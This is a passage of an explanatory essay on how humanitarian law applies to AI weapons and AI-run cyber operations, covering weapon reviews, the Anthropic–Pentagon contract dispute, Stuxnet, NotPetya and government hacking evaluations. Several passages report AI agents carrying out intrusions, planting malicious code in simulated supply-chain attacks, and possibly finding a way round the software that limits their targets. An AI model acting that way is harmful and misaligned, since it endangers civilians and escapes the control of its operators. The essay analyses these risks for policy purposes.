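IHL does not require companies to review what they make. A government may still have to examine a private weapon, for example when deciding whether to license its export, and Buchan counts that as "study" under Article 36. He also argues that the duty to ensure respect for IHL obliges states to prevent companies within their jurisdiction from developing or supplying weapons that cannot comply with it. If he is right, IHL restricts some private development, but only through the state. The restriction would apply to weapons that are indiscriminate in every setting, but would not stop a company from training a model that an army could use lawfully in some places and unlawfully in others.

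A supplier's employees can themselves be criminally liable, but mainly if they know what their customer is doing. The Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Iraq large quantities of a chemical used to make mustard gas. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes because he knew that Iraq would use the chemical for chemical weapons. An engineer who keeps adapting targeting software for a customer known to be using it to attack civilians could face a similar risk in some national courts. Engineers who trained the underlying general-purpose model without knowing about the attacks would not face that risk.

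Laws written specifically for AI mostly leave out military uses. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, a narrower exemption than the complete exclusion of defence that Constantin (2026) describes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The Act still covers a general-purpose model on sale to the European public, even if an army is also a customer. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, also excludes matters of national defence. A company that builds only targeting software is therefore outside both, and its customer's legal review may be the only one the software gets.

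### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can set their own limits by contract. In early 2026, a dispute over such limits began between Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts both sides agreed on.

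American intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The court called this a "purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and could not directly see what the department did with the model.

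In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake might be. On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. On 26 February Amodei refused in a public statement, but accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

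The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He accused the company of trying to make the department obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage government systems, and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes.

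| Court | Ruling | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, California | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | Government's appeal against an earlier order still open in October |
| Federal appeals court, Washington, DC | 25 September 2026, for the government by two votes to one | Anthropic's request for a rehearing undecided on 20 November |

In California, the government argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, citing the company's hostility in the press. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it due process. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* reports that Lin set aside that designation and the order to contractors. After the ruling, Anthropic said it was focused on "working productively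 with the government", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The Washington court dealt with a separate designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises the majority's view that the secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology and had not exceeded his powers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

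Without waiting for the outcome, the department had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by 10 September, Constantin reported. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, expected the rest to follow within weeks.

The judges in both cases dealt with free speech, fair procedure and the government's powers over its suppliers, not with whether autonomous weapons are lawful. Anthropic's restriction was stricter than American policy, which permits autonomous weapons after a senior review. The department wanted terms under which only that policy and the law would limit its use of Claude.

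Anthropic's reason for the restriction nevertheless overlaps with IHL. If tests showed that a weapon run by Claude could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians, a legal reviewer would have to restrict or reject it whatever the contract allowed. The two sides disagreed about who should make that judgement. A government has good reason not to let a supplier decide how it fights, since the state is responsible for its attacks under IHL. But the supplier may know more than any reviewer about how its model fails. The contract could, for example, require the supplier to give reviewers its test results without giving it a veto.

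The dispute also shows that one company's terms can achieve little. Anthropic's terms bound only one customer, the department, and only for as long as it wanted Claude. The department had other suppliers. The terms also applied only to the department's use of Claude and did not restrict how Anthropic developed it.

### Is "legal restrictions on AI development" accurate?

International law can forbid the development of a weapon, as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 do. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires its members to impose the ban on people and companies in their territory. Such laws would cover a company that built an AI system to design nerve agents for an army. But they would restrict the project because of the weapon, and would apply equally if chemists did the work without AI.

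No treaty in force specifically prohibits developing autonomous weapons. Draft Protocol VI would have prohibited developing some of them, but states did not adopt it. In September 2026, states also removed references to design and development from the GGE's text. The ICRC had argued for a new protocol that August, presenting it as a chance to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons.

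The phrase "legal restrictions on AI development" is misleading when applied to IHL. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review weapons that use AI, starting when they first study them. This duty requires states to examine the weapon but does not limit research, and it does not apply to a laboratory training a general-purpose model.

Reviews can still influence what engineers build, because a ministry has little reason to pay for a weapon its lawyers will not let it use. Buchan reports that some states even check new weapons against rules they expect in the future, probably to avoid wasting money. This influence depends on the strength of the reviews, so it is weakest in states that hold none.

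## Do the same limits reach AI-run cyber operations?

IHL can apply to a cyber operation that switches off an enemy radar, just as it can to an air strike that destroys one. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice described humanitarian law as covering every form of warfare and every kind of weapon, including future ones. But most of the duties from which the ICRC derives the need for human control concern an "attack", and lawyers disagree about which military cyber operations count as attacks. Many cyber operations also take place outside any armed conflict.

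### Is there an armed conflict?

IHL covers cyber operations connected with an ongoing war. About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukrainian forces used. They also cut off remote monitoring of some 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Western governments blamed Russia, which had been in an armed conflict with Ukraine since 2014.

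It is less clear whether hacking alone can start an armed conflict. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), the most widely cited study of the law on cyber operations, was written by experts invited by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia. They could not agree whether Stuxnet, malware that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, involved enough force to start an armed conflict. Hackers with no state behind them could start one only if they were an organised group engaged in intense fighting, which is hard to imagine without physical violence.

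Outside armed conflict, other rules apply, such as the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs, and ordinary criminal law. A gang that shuts down a hospital's computers in peacetime breaks criminal law but does not commit a war crime.

Espionage is mostly outside the rules on attacks, even in wartime, because copying a file is not an act of violence. In 2020 investigators found that Russian intelligence had hidden a back door in an update to SolarWinds network-management software. About 18,000 customers had installed the update, including many civilian organisations, but the hackers used it to steal information, and Russia and the United States were not at war.

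AI agents, programs that plan and take a series of actions towards a goal, already carry out cyber operations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in attempts to break into about 30 organisations. The model did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at a handful of decision points. IHL does not determine whether that was enough human control, because the operation was peacetime spying.

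### When is a cyber operation an attack?

The Tallinn Manual applies Additional Protocol I's definition of attacks as "acts of violence" to any cyber operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. An operation can therefore count as violent because of its consequences, as when someone types a command that opens a dam above a village.

The main dispute is about operations that stop a machine from working without physically damaging it. Most of the Tallinn Manual experts accepted that some loss of function counts as damage, but they disagreed about how much loss is required.

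| View | What counts as damage | Is wiping a computer enough if reinstalling its software repairs it? |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, 2020 | Physical damage only | No |
| Tallinn experts, narrower view | Also a loss of function that requires new physical parts | No |
| Tallinn experts, wider view | Also a loss of function that requires reinstalling the operating system | Yes |
| France, 2019 | Equipment no longer provides its service, and the enemy has to act to restore it | Yes |
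| ICRC, 2019 | Any operation designed to disable a computer or network | Yes |

Germany and New Zealand also accept that an attack need not cause physical damage, and Costa Rica took a similar view in 2023. Even under the strictest test, an operation that only disables something can be an attack if it would foreseeably lead to physical harm, for example by cutting power to hospital ventilators.

The ICRC points out that Article 52 of the Protocol lists "neutralization" of a military objective alongside destruction and capture, which suggests that the drafters were not thinking only of physical damage. Israel's view is closer to the ordinary meaning of "violence", and armies have long jammed radio signals without calling it an attack. The French test is a sensible compromise. It excludes an operation that slows a website for an hour but includes one that forces a water company's engineers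 to rebuild its control system.

If wiping a bank's computers is not an attack, the ICRC's argument for human control loses most of its basis in the treaty text, even if the operators know very little about what their software will do.

Some protection remains, because the duty of constant care covers all military operations and the parties must respect and protect hospitals. Article 54 also makes it unlawful to "render useless" drinking-water installations in order to deny civilians water, which could prohibit hackers from switching off a pumping station for that purpose, even without damaging it. But constant care is a much vaguer duty than the precautions in Article 57, so it is harder to derive specific limits on software from it.

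### Is data an object?

Civilian objects are immune from direct attack, but most of the Tallinn experts thought data are not objects. They relied on the ordinary meaning of the word and on the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which describes an object as something visible and tangible. Israel agrees. On this view, deleting a city's land records would be an attack only if it also caused physical damage, injury or a sufficient loss of function.

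The commentary is weaker evidence than it looks, because its wording was meant to distinguish a physical thing from an "objective" in the sense of an aim, not to address databases. Burning a paper land registry would clearly destroy a civilian object, and the ICRC argues that replacing paper files with digital ones should not reduce that protection. Norway and Costa Rica treat data as objects. France protects civilian "content data", such as documents and records, but not necessarily the code that makes a machine run.

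Protecting every file would also cause difficulties, because deleting one propaganda post from a civilian website would become an attack on a civilian object, while scrambling a radio broadcast of the same message generally would not. The ICRC puts most weight on essential civilian data, such as medical records, tax records and bank accounts. This focus seems the most workable way to apply an old rule to data, but it isn't yet settled law.

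Recent statements have done more to confirm that IHL applies than to resolve these disputes. The African Union and the European Union issued common positions in 2024. That October, the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, whose members include the parties to the Geneva Conventions, adopted a consensus resolution on protecting civilians from digital operations in war.

### Is malware a weapon that states must review?

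The Tallinn experts considered code a weapon if it is designed or used to cause the kind of harm that makes an operation an attack. States party to Additional Protocol I would then have to review it under Article 36. Michael Schmitt, who led the Tallinn project, and Jeffrey Biller disputed this in a 2019 article. They argued that code is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare, because it causes harm only indirectly, through another system. Operations that use code can still be methods of warfare, which Article 36 also covers. The US Air Force has avoided the question since 2011 by requiring legal reviews of cyber capabilities as well as weapons.

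AI makes it harder to decide what the reviewers should examine. They can test a piece of malware before anyone uses it, but an agent may write new code during an operation to suit the network it has entered. Because the reviewers can't see that code in advance, they would have to review the agent, including what it may change, which systems it may enter, and what stops it from exceeding those permissions.

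### Stuxnet and NotPetya

The malware programs Stuxnet and NotPetya both spread by themselves, with very different results. Stuxnet changed the speed of centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but no government has admitted creating it. NotPetya entered Ukrainian companies in June 2017 through an update to tax software, then spread through the internal networks of international firms. It looked like ransomware, but paying did not restore the files. Western governments attribute it to Russian military intelligence, and Russia denies responsibility.

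| | Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | NotPetya, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| What it was built to damage | Industrial controllers with a specific configuration | Any Windows computer it could get into |
| Limit on spread | Three computers for each infected USB drive | No effective limit |
| Limit on time | Stopped spreading in June 2012 | No known expiry date |
| Reach | About 100,000 computers, some 60% of them in Iran | Companies and hospitals in dozens of countries |
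| Estimated harm | About 1,000 centrifuges | More than $10 billion |

The figures for Stuxnet's spread come from the security company Symantec, and the damage estimates from a Washington research institute (centrifuges) and a White House assessment (NotPetya). A limit of three sounds strict, but a limit on each copy does not limit the total. If each infected computer goes on to infect *R* others, then:

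computers infected after *g* rounds = 1 + *R* + *R*² + … + *R*ᵍ

If each infected computer infects three others on average (*R* = 3), one infection grows to 88,573 after ten rounds. If *R* is 0.5, the average total stays below two, however long the malware runs. This model is simplified, since Stuxnet also spread over local networks and many of its copies infected nothing further, but it shows why a program with a built-in limit on spread can still reach computers around the world.

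The makers of Stuxnet had little control over where it spread, but a good deal over what it damaged. On nearly all the computers it reached, it found none of the controllers it targeted and did no physical harm, although the owners had to remove it. The Tallinn experts thought that malware that spreads widely but damages only specific enemy equipment would not be indiscriminate merely because it spreads.

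NotPetya's makers controlled neither. Companies worldwide used the tax software because they did business in Ukraine, so anyone planning the operation should have expected the malware to spread beyond Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. NotPetya also disrupted a hospital group in Pennsylvania.

Stuxnet, which physically destroyed equipment, was better controlled than NotPetya but not necessarily lawful. There may have been no armed conflict, and a uranium enrichment plant is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action. NotPetya took place during an armed conflict, but most of its victims could repair their machines by reinstalling software. On the Israeli view and the narrower Tallinn view, much of NotPetya was therefore not an attack, so the ban on indiscriminate attacks did not apply to it. On the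 French and ICRC views, it was an attack, and almost certainly an indiscriminate one. There is good reason to prefer this wider test, because the narrower one would leave most of NotPetya outside the rules on attacks and so protect civilians poorly.

### When an agent chooses its own route

Stuxnet followed instructions that people had written for a plant they had studied. An AI agent can start with a goal, such as disabling an air-defence command post, and work out for itself which computers to enter. In a 2019 paper on military AI, the ICRC wrote that systems able to find and exploit weaknesses by themselves might count as "digital autonomous weapons" and raise similar questions about human control.

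Many of the limits that states have discussed for physical weapons have a counterpart in software, though some work badly.

| Limit on a physical weapon | Cyber counterpart | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | A list of permitted systems, or a check before doing damage | Soldiers and civilians may share one server |
| Area | A list of permitted networks | A company's network can cross many borders |
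| Duration | An expiry date | Damage and back doors remain afterwards |
| Number of engagements | A central count of the systems entered or changed | Fails once copies spread by themselves |
| Keeping civilians away | Choosing an isolated military network | Impossible on most shared networks |
| Deactivation | Cutting off the agent's computing power or connection | Code it has left behind may keep running |

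Physical distance does not protect civilians from a cyber operation the way it protects them from a Harpy over an empty sea. A military headquarters may rent space from a commercial cloud provider that also stores a clinic's records. Under the Protocol, the defending side must keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible, but few armed forces could run everything on separate networks.

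A cyber tool can also outlive the operation. A missile destroys itself when it explodes, but anyone who finds malware can study and reuse it. UNIDIR gives the example of EternalBlue, an exploit that a government agency had developed. A hacking group stole and published it, and the WannaCry ransomware of May 2017 and NotPetya both used it. A time limit on the original operation does not prevent such reuse.

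In some ways an AI agent can be easier to control than a worm (malware that copies itself from computer to computer). The most capable models need powerful hardware, so an agent will often run on its operator's own servers and send commands to the target. The operator can then record each action, block commands to systems that are not on an approved list and stop the agent at once. An agent may also recognise that it has entered a hospital's network, which the NotPetya worm could not do. These advantages disappear if the agent releases code that spreads on its own.

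To reach a military server, an AI agent may have to break into a civilian company's server and may crash it, whereas a missile usually does no harm to the towns it flies over. A commander who wants to limit the effects of a cyber operation therefore has to decide what the agent may do to everything else it finds, as well as approve the final target.

One reasonable arrangement would let the AI agent explore systems by itself, forbid it to alter any that are not on a permitted list, and require a person to approve any action meant to cause damage. IHL does not specify this arrangement, but if the operation is an attack, it would be one way to meet the duties to verify the target and limit civilian harm. In 2023, the ICRC's legal advisers gave civilian hackers a simpler rule against using tools that spread automatically and damage military and civilian objects indiscriminately.

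Cyber defence can leave less time for human judgement, because software that blocks an intruder on a military's own network has to act in a fraction of a second. Blocking harms nobody outside the network, but striking back at the source could, because attackers often work through hijacked computers and the apparent source may be a school's server. Software that does both is the cyber version of iPRAW's example of an air-defence system that also fires back.

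### How capable the agents are

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published the results of its hardest hacking test on 1 December 2026. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the test, called Zero Energy, as a simulation of a company network whose design had been through a security review. The institute had not planted any way in, so the models had to find one.

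| OpenAI model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in 12 of 12 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. No human helped the models. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

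The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test whose conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to carry out attacks, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The paper cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on. This caveat offers little reassurance about military use, since a military that wanted an attacking agent would want the safeguards off.

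Progress has been very fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the institute's earlier test, an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation on real software and hardware, reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

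OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, among other things, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target "given only a high level desired goal". An officer who gives an agent only a goal does not know how the agent will pursue it, and so cannot assess beforehand the harm the agent may do along the way.

Breaking into a network is also a different skill from leaving other systems unharmed, and the number of successful runs measures only the ability to break in. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) describes another of the institute's exercises, more relevant to the risk to other systems, in which the model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. The exercise touched no real systems, and the rate may be quite different under other instructions.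 But a real attack of this kind could reach every organisation that installed the code, much as NotPetya reached foreign companies through tax software.

The results also suggest that people would have time to intervene. An agent takes each step far faster than a person could, but even the quickest run lasted more than five hours. Waiting ten minutes for an officer to approve the final, damaging step would have added about 3% to that run. Speed is therefore a poor argument for letting an agent decide alone when to cause damage in a planned operation, though it is a good argument for automatic defence. Secrecy is a stronger argument, because contact with the operator may expose the agent.

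A Harpy loitering munition cannot change its own search area, but an AI agent that can find unknown weaknesses in a well-defended network might also find one in the software meant to restrict it to its list of permitted targets. Reviewers would therefore need to test that software against the agent itself and put the controls where the agent cannot reach them.

### The Pentagon's exclusion

The American directive on autonomy in weapons does not apply to AI agents that run cyber operations. The 2012 version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09*, excluded "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". People familiar with the drafting told UNIDIR that the choice was pragmatic, because dealing with the special problems of cyber operations would have delayed an urgent policy on robotic weapons.

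The 2023 version of the directive, the latest publicly available, still excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". Haste may explain the exclusion in 2012, but not why the Department of Defense kept it a decade later. The directive covers non-kinetic force, so a jammer that chooses enemy radars by itself must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", even though it needs no senior review. Oddly, an agent that hacks into the same radars and switches them off is exempt from the whole directive, including its limits on time and area.

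The law of war still applies to AI-run cyber operations, and the Pentagon's law of war manual has a chapter on cyber operations. The White House memorandum of June 2026 also requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". That would include cyber agents. But this requirement is a general aim, without the directive's detailed rules on testing and design, and it does not specify who must judge an attack.

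The directive update that the memorandum ordered could close the gap. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued in July that the update should clarify where AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step actions fit into the department's definitions.

### The UN's cyber talks since 2017

The UN's cyber groups had not discussed human control by 2017, when the fifth expert group failed to agree. In 2018 the General Assembly set up a sixth expert group and a working group open to all states, and both produced consensus reports in 2021. The expert group noted that IHL applies to cyber operations only in armed conflict, and called for more study of how and when the law's principles apply. A second open working group met from 2021 to July 2025, and its final report provided for a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, to replace it.

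When states raised AI in these talks, they mainly said it could make malicious hacking faster and more effective. None of the agreed reports through July 2025 requires human control over a cyber operation or explains what such control would involve. In December 2024 the Assembly began separate discussions of military AI, which are broad enough to include cyber operations.

The CCW talks are unlikely to fill the gap, because the GGE's 2026 description covers only weapons capable of killing. UNIDIR pointed out in 2017 that cyber operations could have lethal effects, so a government could argue that an agent built to sabotage a chemical plant fits the description. That argument would be much harder to make for an agent built to wipe computers, although it could do far more damage than many weapons the description plainly covers.

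### What would settle the point

Governments could resolve much of the legal dispute by stating whether disabling a computer is an attack and whether essential civilian data are objects. Statements about particular operations would count for more than general ones. When Western governments blamed Russia for NotPetya in 2018, they called it reckless and indiscriminate but did not say whether they considered it an attack under IHL. A military manual that cited Article 57 as the legal basis for a duty to forecast a cyber operation's effects would be good evidence, as would a manual that gave legal reasons for its rules on physical weapons.

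The technical dispute needs a different kind of test, which an institute could run on a simulated network where a military target shares servers with a clinic and a power company. The institute could give an agent a list of permitted systems and count how often it enters, alters or crashes any others, then repeat the runs with defenders present and the operator's connection cut. Even if the agent reached its target every time, a commander who knew that it crashed the clinic's systems in one run out of five would have great difficulty justifying its use on such a network.
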